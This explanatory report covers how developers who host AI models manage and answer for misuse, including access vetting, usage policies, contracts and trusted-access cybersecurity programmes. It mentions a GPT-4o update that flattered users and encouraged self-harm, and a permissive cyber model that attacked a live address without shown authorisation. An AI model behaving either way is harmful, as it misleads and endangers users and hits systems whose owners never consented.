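# How developers who host AI models remain responsible for misuse of them

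## What it means to host a model and answer for its use

A hosted AI model runs on servers its developer controls. People use it remotely, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights of such an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it can do so without the developer's help or knowledge.

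The choice between these two kinds of release affects the developer's responsibility. A firm that hosts a model keeps the model and runs it for each request, which it could decline, whereas a knife maker loses sight of each knife once a shop has sold it. Some users misuse hosted models by harming people with them or breaking the developer's rules, intentionally or not. How far the developer must answer for that misuse depends partly on what it can see and change.

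### The path of a request

A small software company might sell a writing assistant without having its own model. Such a company is an application builder, and it pays a developer for access to a model. When a user types a request, the builder's software usually adds instructions, such as to write only business letters, and sends the whole text to the developer's API with a key that identifies the builder's account. The developer's servers check the key, run the model on the text, and return the model's answer to the builder's software, which shows it to the user.

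The developer can intervene at any of these steps. It can close the account or run a classifier on the request or the answer. A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that labels text as permitted or suspect. In its documentation for builders, OpenAI describes delaying the answer to a suspect user while it runs further checks, and withholding the answer if the request fails them. Builders can also attach a string to each request that stands for one end user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier, so that the developer can trace abuse to that person. OpenAI warns in its rules on suspicious cybersecurity activity that the builder's whole organisation may temporarily lose access if there is no identifier.

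Developers who host models usually keep a record of requests after answering them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. Developers disagree about how much they need to keep. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and since June 2026 it has required 30 days of retention for business customers who use its most capable models. OpenAI also wants to see patterns over time, but it was testing a system that sends it a narrow safety signal without the underlying conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

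Even complete logs contain only text. If a model helps write a letter, the logs don't show whether the user sent it, who received it or whether its contents were true. Tse, Galeev and colleagues observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer who hosts a model can enforce its rules and monitor usage but still has a narrow view of what people do with the answers.

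### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named this arrangement and developed a theory of it. Under structured access, the developer lets people interact with the system's capabilities but limits, by technical and sometimes bureaucratic means, how they can use, modify and reproduce it. The aim is to prevent harmful use, "whether the harm is intended by the user or not". The developer therefore has to guard against both deliberate misuse and accidents, such as an honest user relying on a wrong answer. Shevlane compares the developer to a laboratory that prints DNA to order and has to screen the orders, because the same service could help a medical researcher or someone building a bioweapon.

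The theory starts from the idea that software is both information and a tool. A model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it also performs tasks when it runs, such as drafting the conclusion of an essay. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. Earlier debate mostly concerned which information to publish. Shevlane argues that selective publication works badly for technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of know-how enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Published information also spreads from one recipient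 to the next, and nobody can take it back.

One of Shevlane's two groups of developer controls, use controls, governs who may use the system, for what purposes and how much. Some use controls are built into the software, as when a developer trains a model so that it never learns a dangerous capability. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients can vet applicants and reject those who plan to use it for diagnosis, rather than remove medicine from the training data. Procedures can allow some uses and block others that require the same knowledge, which is hard to do inside the model.

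Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from getting round the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. A user with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had trained it not to do. A user without a copy may try to train an imitation on the hosted model's answers, but quotas on requests make that harder. Shevlane sees poor prospects for protecting a model that runs on users' own machines, for instance by encrypting the weights. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch how people use it, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane also raises the objection that this concentrates power in developers' hands.

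### The GPT-3 API

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI began letting outsiders use in June 2020. OpenAI had released smaller versions of its predecessor, GPT-2, first because it was concerned about fake news articles, but it could not control any version once people had downloaded it. It did not publish GPT-3's weights. OpenAI gave three reasons at the time: sales would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access. Commercial interest and caution both favoured this decision, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

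At first OpenAI admitted only approved customers, and application builders had to pass a review before launching a product. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who its end users were and how the builder would deal with misuse. By Shevlane's account, the company considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It did not want builders to offer a chatbot that would talk about anything, but one that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass. A builder could restrict a chatbot by placing sample questions and answers before each user's question, including a polite refusal to discuss a presidential election. Because OpenAI received every prompt, it could in theory notice if the builder later dropped the restriction.

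OpenAI encountered forms of misuse that it had not prepared for. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff had worried about long misleading articles and had capped the length of answers, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations. Meanwhile, the company had stopped hundreds of actors, some of whom sought uses it had not foreseen or had thought rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A developer that hosts its model can evidently discover kinds of misuse that it failed to imagine. OpenAI did not estimate how much misuse it missed.

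OpenAI relaxed its checks before access as it grew more confident in its ability to detect misuse. It had ended the waiting list by March 2022, and the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025) shows that from November 2022 builders no longer had to register their applications. Most of the control thus moved from approval before use to monitoring for violations during use, although developers now vet users again before granting some high-risk capabilities.

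### Where control ends at release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release options, from models no outsider can use, through API access and fine-tuning by API (further training on the user's own data), to weights, data and code that anyone can download, with or without licence restrictions. A developer's control after release depends mainly on whether users access the model through a service or have the weights themselves.

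*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. The company has also released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it but could not have recalled the copies. A developer can ship safety filters with open weights, but users can switch them off, and with enough further training they can also undo the safeguards inside the model. The developer also cannot see who is running it.

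In return, open weights let researchers examine the model directly, organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of less common languages adapt the model when its developer hasn't done so for them. Tse and colleagues, who wrote for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, add that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and skill that mainly well-resourced actors could use them to cause harm. They also argue that developers should set stricter limits before an open release because developers can do so little afterwards. An open-weight developer therefore makes most of its decisions before publication, while a developer that hosts its model keeps making them for as long as the service runs.

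### The people in the chain

A single request can involve five parties. The developer trained the model, and a cloud company may own the machines it runs on. The application builder designs the product and deals with its customers. The user gives the instructions, and a third party who did not use the system may suffer the harm. One firm can fill several of these roles. When someone uses ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI is both the developer and the application builder.

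Offering a model through a cloud company can change what its developer sees. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other firms' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS runs the accounts that hold those models, and the developers cannot access those accounts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted that model had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* now labels that setting "legacy" and describes another, in which Amazon's own staff do the reviewing because some developers require human review as a condition of access. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share the retained content with developers. A developer in that position no longer sees the conversations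 directly and exerts its influence through a contract.

Agreements can also shift duties from one party to another. OpenAI, for example, makes customers who keep their content out of its logs responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. The more parties share the work, the harder it becomes to tell who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and perhaps none would have been fatal alone. Deliberate misuse of a hosted model differs in that the user has clearly done wrong, which makes it tempting to ignore whether anyone else was also responsible.

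### Four senses of responsibility

Some of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, for the loss of the ship and, a court found, for his negligence, each in a different sense. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to distinguish causing an outcome, having a task or duty that concerns it, being legally liable for it, and being morally responsible for it. An AI system can cause things and have tasks, but in their view it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so an inquiry into either has to continue until it reaches people or institutions.

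Suppose a man uses the writing assistant to compose emails that look like security notices from a bank. He sends them to four hundred people, and a retired teacher who believes one of them loses her savings.

The developer was certainly a cause of her loss. Porter and colleagues propose a test on which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The set here includes the man's plan, the text, the act of sending it and the teacher's trust. The developer supplied the text, and without it the other conditions would not suffice. By the same reasoning, the builder and the cloud company were causes too. This holds even if the man might have written something as good by himself. The test is easy to meet, and it has to be, because causation is only a precondition of blame and liability.

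On the same account, an actor is morally responsible for an outcome if it caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a standard of care or respect for others. The man meets every condition. Whether the developer does depends largely on what it knows. It knows in general that some users commit fraud, which is why OpenAI, for one, bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". But it may know nothing about this man, and a single bank notice can be innocent, since banks and people who teach staff to recognise scams also write them. The case for blaming the developer is stronger if he has asked for hundreds of variants, a classifier has flagged them and nobody at the company has looked.

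Legal liability depends on the country's laws. In common-law systems a crime generally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and the developer did not intend to defraud anyone. The teacher's more likely route is a civil claim for negligence. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a loss within the scope of that duty. The duty would be the hardest of these to show, because she is a stranger to the developer and another person chose to harm her. The developer's contract with the builder would seldom help her, because she is not a party to it.

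The task of prevention, unlike the others, exists before anyone has sent an email, and a company can neglect it for years without anyone being harmed. Porter and colleagues hold that such a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable for whoever has it and compatible with that actor's other duties. By those criteria, no single party here can be responsible for all of it. The developer can refuse requests and look for patterns across accounts, but it cannot see the teacher's inbox, while the builder may know its customers' names and businesses. A developer that has promised not to retain conversations cannot also be responsible for searching them a week later, so it must give up one of the two commitments. If the developer did its part with reasonable care and the man deceived it anyway, it was still a cause of the loss, though hardly to blame for it.

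The answers change again when nobody means harm. Imagine that a charity's volunteer asks the same assistant for a fundraising letter, and the model invents a promise that a sponsor will double every gift. The volunteer sends the letter without noticing, and donors give money because of the promise. The volunteer should have read the letter more carefully, but blaming only the volunteer would make them what Porter and colleagues, borrowing a term, call a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person, who absorbs the blame for failures elsewhere in the system. The developer is better placed than any volunteer to know how often its model makes things up, and it can change the model for everyone who uses the service.

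## Deciding who gets access

A developer's first chance to prevent misuse comes when someone asks for an account. OpenAI stopped approving each customer years ago, and most people now get an account after a few automatic checks. Developers more closely vet people who want capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. This practice, known as trusted access, is most developed in cybersecurity, because repairing a software flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge.

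### From registration to removal

An ordinary registration gives the developer little more than an email address and, on a paid plan, a billing record. OpenAI has also used Persona, an identity-verification company, to check new sign-ups against sanctions lists. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in 2025 that Persona screened users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists.

Companies that want certain advanced models through the API face a further check, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. Someone has to submit a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and one ID can vouch for only one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI sometimes asks ordinary users for ID too and makes no exceptions, as it warns them in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

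An identity document also confirms the holder's age, which a typed date of birth cannot do. OpenAI rejects applicants to its cybersecurity programme if their ID shows they are under 18. It does not offer the programme in every region.

Vetting a company takes more steps, which OpenAI sets out in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The company fills in an intake form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI itself checks whether the company is eligible and suitable. After approval, a company administrator still has to switch on the new access for particular staff or projects. OpenAI makes the answers and assurances on the form part of its contract with the company, so a false answer would presumably be a breach.

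A developer can later withdraw access it has granted. OpenAI can suspend access to the models concerned if it detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer who wants access back before seven days are up has to contact support. People can also lose trusted access without misusing anything. A member who turns off the required account protection can lose approval, and turning it back on does not restore approval. The member has to repeat the identity check, and OpenAI may refuse.

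### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. These measures also got in the way of honest security work. As OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI therefore let individuals verify their identity on a website and companies apply for whole teams. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask for an invitation. According to its *Cyber Safety* documentation, OpenAI hoped at the time that very few users would need the programme.

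In April OpenAI announced that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, and members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without the source code. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers who wanted no data retention or who came through another company's platform, because it could see less of what they were doing.

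OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on identity checks and other objective signals of trust, and to automate the decisions over time. This could make access depend less on connections or one employee's opinion. But OpenAI still chooses the signals, and its support staff will not tell rejected applicants which check they failed.

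The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two main tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as simulating attacks. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first offered the model only to selected Red customers.

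### One researcher's request

After a company installs the fix for a published flaw in its web software, a researcher there may want to check the fix by attacking a test copy. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, shows a request of this kind and the responses at different levels of access.

On an ordinary account, either OpenAI's safeguards flagged the conversation or GPT-5.5 declined to write the attack and offered harmless help instead, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, then ran both.

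The researcher next asked the model to run the attack against a live machine at a given web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and offered to help check systems that the researcher's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, carried out the attack and returned details of the machine's operating system. The target was a test machine, but the request, as OpenAI printed it, contained no evidence that the researcher had permission to attack that address. OpenAI had already decided to trust the account, so the owner of a real machine would have depended on that earlier vetting and any later monitoring for protection.

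OpenAI later compared the tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) by measuring how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model's training still led it to refuse nearly all of these requests. The test did not cover the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

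One sample request, which a thief could have sent word for word, was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the tool.

Even after approval, OpenAI may block a member's request or route it to a fallback model. Its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also keep their standard safeguards for Blue members.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

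By April 2026, Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It first gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. It also wanted time to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

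Choosing partners this way gave Anthropic considerable influence over who could defend themselves with its best model. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. It reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is a substantial benefit, although finding flaws is only the first step in fixing them.

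Within six months, Anthropic went from reserving Mythos for selected organisations to accepting applications from independent researchers. In October it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. It moved the members of Project Glasswing to the highest tier, and individuals can apply for the lowest. Shao reports that Google has also begun offering vetted defenders a frontier model without cybersecurity guardrails.

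These announcements give rough numbers of people and organisations admitted, but not of applicants or rejections. So outsiders cannot work out how selective either programme is or how often it turns away honest researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that reviews for its middle tier are taking longer than the two-week target because of demand.

The main terms in late 2026, from OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, were as follows.

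| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
| Higher tiers | Red needs separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber needs another | Red Team Access (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25), for organisations only |
| Identity | Identity check for individuals, business verification for organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, plus registration details for organisations |
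| Account security | Hardware key for individuals, single sign-on for Red organisations | Multi-factor login and API keys replaced every seven days; no API keys in the higher tiers |
| Security work for customers | Forbidden | Needs separate approval for each service |
| After a rejection | Another attempt if the verification system offers one | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own testing team has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power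 grids.

### What the checks establish

An identity check links an account to a real person. A login check then shows that whoever is signing in holds that person's credentials. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* separates these two controls. Neither reveals what the person plans to do, so a criminal with a valid passport could still pass the identity check.

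Professional records are somewhat better evidence, because an accredited firm has done legitimate work before and could lose its business if it abused its access. But one of its employees could still misuse the model, and a person with a clean record can commit a first offence. Vetting may also deter misuse, since the developer can name users to the police or sue them for breaking their assurances, but this works only if somebody detects it.

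Vetting does not prevent accidents either. An honest researcher may mistype an address, or a model working on its own may attack a system the researcher never meant to include. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", meaning harmful users or harmful behaviour by the model itself. It advises members to run these models in isolated environments and to specify which systems they may touch. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

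However, vetting can weaken a developer's excuse of ignorance. A developer may know nothing about the man who used a writing assistant to imitate a bank, but it knows much more about someone it has vetted and given a tool it considers too dangerous for the public. Careful vetting helps a developer meet the standard of care in Porter and colleagues' test for blame, but one that skipped its own checks would have trouble defending itself.

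### Stolen, resold and second accounts

Vetting an account's owner does not help if someone else uses the account. In June 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger account security from individuals with access to its most permissive models. It then announced that all individual members would need hardware security keys from 1 September, but later gave existing members until 1 October, according to its help pages.

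A hardware key is a small device that stores a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. The secret part of the passkey stays on the device, so a fake login page cannot capture it and a thief cannot copy it from a laptop's files. OpenAI rejects passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose. It also deliberately slows account recovery. A member who has lost every key can start recovery with a saved code but must then wait 48 hours, and one who has lost the codes too may never get the account back.

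The hardware key protects the login, but much work with hosted models goes through the API, and anyone who copies an API key can use it until it expires or the owner cancels it. Anthropic therefore forbids API keys in its higher tiers. In its lowest tier, it limits how long they last and will stop accepting them from 15 December. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. An intruder inside the customer's network might still be able to use it.

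None of this stops an approved member from deliberately sharing access, which both companies try to prevent through their terms. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a customer's own staff and own security work. Anthropic permits some services for clients if the customer's staff operate the model and hand over only finished work, but it does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also limits the number of users and admits only members of the team named in the application, which makes large-scale resale harder. A firm secretly running requests for an outsider would look much like a firm doing its own work, so to detect it the developer would have to notice a change in the requests.

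Someone banned from an ordinary account can register again with a new email address. The shooter at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, for example, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Identity checks make a return harder because the developer can recognise the same document or face. Requiring them for everyone would make bans more effective, but hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong would have to hand over their documents to use a chatbot.

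### The costs for those left out

Strict checks keep out some honest people. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said that OpenAI rejected them after they had passed Persona's identity check. Anthropic had admitted the same researcher to its own programme without difficulty. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

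Other applicants have had trouble with location or with the new security rules. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a person in Saudi Arabia, where OpenAI offers its API, reported about ten failed attempts with an ID card and a passport. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April wrote that their work email address was ineligible for the new account protection. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, but the identity check then failed on that account. These individual complaints cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that a rejected applicant may be unable to find out whether a rule, a suspicion or a software fault caused the rejection.

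OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but its support staff still cannot overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI apologised, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It tells people in excluded regions that it may add more regions and that they can still use ChatGPT, but this is little help to researchers whose work ordinary ChatGPT refuses to do.

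People without an institution have fewer options even when the checks work as intended. Anthropic's two higher tiers are closed to individuals, however good their record. A small testing firm with no accreditation or comparable proof must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. In biology, OpenAI offers trusted access to researchers at approved organisations. These rules are understandable, since an institution can supervise its staff and answer for them, but the rules favour established institutions over newcomers.

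In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) worries about open-source software, which large companies depend on but volunteers often maintain. O'Shei argues that restricted access gives big firms a head start, while independent maintainers without corporate security budgets have to deal with whatever flaws the new tools uncover. O'Shei accepts that restrictions buy time but expects equivalent models to become widely available eventually.

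Both developers have tried to address this concern. OpenAI reported in April that its free security scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, and it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Project Glasswing. It later set up a fund with $35 million in credits, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The fund gives grants to organisations that help maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. These measures partly answer O'Shei, because maintainers can benefit without passing the checks for the highest tiers. But a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports also needs time to fix the flaws, and model credits cover only part of that work.

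## Usage policies and the companies that build on a model

Everyone with an account, vetted or not, must follow the developer's usage policy. Companies that build applications on the model also agree to commercial terms, which make them responsible for what their own customers do with it. The developer can enforce these rules only if somebody notices when a user breaks them.

### What developers forbid

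OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models) all forbid the sexual exploitation of children, support for terrorism, and intimate images of real people without their consent. Google puts these near the top of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the longest and most detailed list. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. SpaceXSI (2026) has a much shorter list and begins it by asking users to "be a good human".

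The developers' policies differ in many other ways. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, academic dishonesty, political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic bans erotic chats and any use of its models to suggest whom the police should arrest or how a court should sentence someone. Both forbid work on conventional weapons, whereas SpaceXSI names only biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. A company that switches to another developer's model may therefore have to drop a feature that the previous developer allowed.

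Some prohibitions protect the developer's business as well as the public. The first change listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) is a clearer ban on using its models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That is a real risk, but the ban also holds back competitors. SpaceXSI goes further and forbids customers to use its model's answers to develop any competing product.

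Some customers can get exceptions. OpenAI may exempt a partner from some restrictions after considering the partner's identity, plans and safeguards. Since 20 November, it has explicitly required customers to get its approval before using its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Google also allows some exceptions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The rules that bind an important customer may therefore be in a contract that the public cannot read.

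### Medical, legal and financial uses

OpenAI lets builders offer tools that give the kind of tailored advice that requires a licence, provided that a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This rule covers tools that people offer to others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash does not break it. Builders also may not suggest that the AI itself holds a licence.

OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, although OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians must verify the product's answers and may not base a decision about a patient mainly on them. They also may not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. OpenAI describes its financial products as "for informational purposes only" and leaves users responsible for their decisions.

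Anthropic requires human review when someone uses its Claude models for what it calls a high-risk recommendation, such as changing a patient's dose, preparing a tax return, refusing a loan or ranking job applicants. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or receives it as advice. The person affected must also be told clearly that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, where a mistake would cost the insurer money but not harm the customer.

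In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to uses in which consumers see the model's output. They now cover anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, which would include an employer that ranks applicants without showing them the ranking.

Anthropic has similar requirements for machines that could injure someone. If Claude controls a robot arm in a warehouse, for example, a qualified person must be able to watch the arm and stop it at any time. The arm itself or a separate controller must enforce the limits on speed and force, so that they still hold if the model makes a mistake.

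SpaceXSI prohibits automated high-stakes decisions about matters such as credit, jobs, housing and medical care, and describes no form of human review that would make them acceptable. Google prohibits all clinical use of its API, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

### What builders take on

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a builder is responsible for all activity on its account. It must warn its users that the model's factual statements may be false, and must answer reasonable questions from Anthropic about its identity and how it uses the service. The usage policy also requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic acknowledges that its own safety features can fail and calls its partners "a second line of defense".

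SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) require a builder to have legally enforceable terms with its users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's own terms do. If either company suspects a breach, it must tell the other, and both must share relevant logs on reasonable request. The builder must also promptly cut off an offending user if SpaceXSI reasonably asks it to.

SpaceXSI has no direct contract with those users, but it allows them to build products on top of the builder's product and offer these to other people. The chain can grow longer while SpaceXSI's contract remains with the first company.

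OpenAI now requires prior approval for platforms that let others use its models directly, but not for products that only use a model to power their own features. This distinction makes sense because a writing assistant limits what its users can do with the model, while a platform that forwards any request could be serving builders OpenAI has never heard of.

### Who pays and who loses access

The terms also determine which company pays if an outsider sues. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Developers give builders a fairly narrow one, for claims that the model or its answers infringe someone's intellectual property, and builders give developers a broader one. The table compares three agreements. It uses OpenAI's May 2025 version, though a newer one took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

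| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer covers builder for | Intellectual-property claims over permitted, paid use | Intellectual-property claims over the service | Intellectual-property claims over authorised use |
| Builder covers developer for | Claims over submitted data or breaches of the usage policy, including by users | Claims over breaches of the agreement, the builder's application or its content | Claims over unauthorised use, the builder's product or the deletion of content under zero data retention |
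| Notice before suspension | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Reasonable efforts, but none if the situation requires it | Usually two business days to fix the problem, but none for illegal activity or urgent security risks |

Suppose the writing assistant that the man used to imitate a bank ran on Claude, and the teacher who lost her savings sued Anthropic. The assistant's builder would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment because its user had broken the ban on phishing, even if the builder knew nothing about him. Anthropic would lose this protection to the extent that the claim arose from its own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of the law.

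The teacher could still sue Anthropic, though a user's breach of the terms can also serve as a defence in court. The indemnity would only decide which company finally paid, and a small builder might not be able to pay. All three agreements generally cap each side's liability at a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to indemnities, so a builder that had spent a few hundred dollars on the API could owe far more than that.

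Under its *Service terms*, OpenAI does not indemnify customers for infringing answers if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives builders a financial reason to leave those features on, although most misuse has little to do with copyright claims.

Losing access may worry a builder more than a lawsuit. Anthropic can suspend a builder's entire account if it reasonably believes that any one user is breaking its policy, and it accepts no liability for the builder's losses. The builder's other customers could then lose the service too. This gives builders a strong reason to watch their users, but also a reason to remove people on weak evidence. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to start with a milder step, asking the builder to remove the offending user. If the builder did not act promptly, OpenAI would remove the user itself.

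### One rule from developer to patient

A company might build an app on Claude and sell it to clinics, whose patients use it to ask about their medicines. If a patient asks what her blood-pressure tablets do, the answer is general information, and Anthropic's rule on high-risk recommendations does not apply. If she then asks whether she should stop taking them because she feels dizzy, the answer could change her treatment, so a qualified person has to review it before she receives it, even though nobody involved wants to harm anyone.

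The company accepted this rule when it agreed to Anthropic's terms. It might pass on part of the rule in its contracts with the clinics, for instance by requiring each clinic to provide a nurse to review the answers. The patient has no such duty, although Anthropic's policy also applies to her because she submits text to its model.

Each party could detect a different breach. Anthropic may be able to see the patient's question and the model's answer, but not whether the app held the answer for a nurse to review or showed it immediately. The company that makes the app can check this in its own software. It may also notice if a nurse approves every answer within two seconds, which is too fast for the "meaningful" review that Anthropic requires. The clinic knows whether the nurse is qualified. The patient can see whether the app mentions AI, but she can't tell whether a nurse has checked the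 answer.

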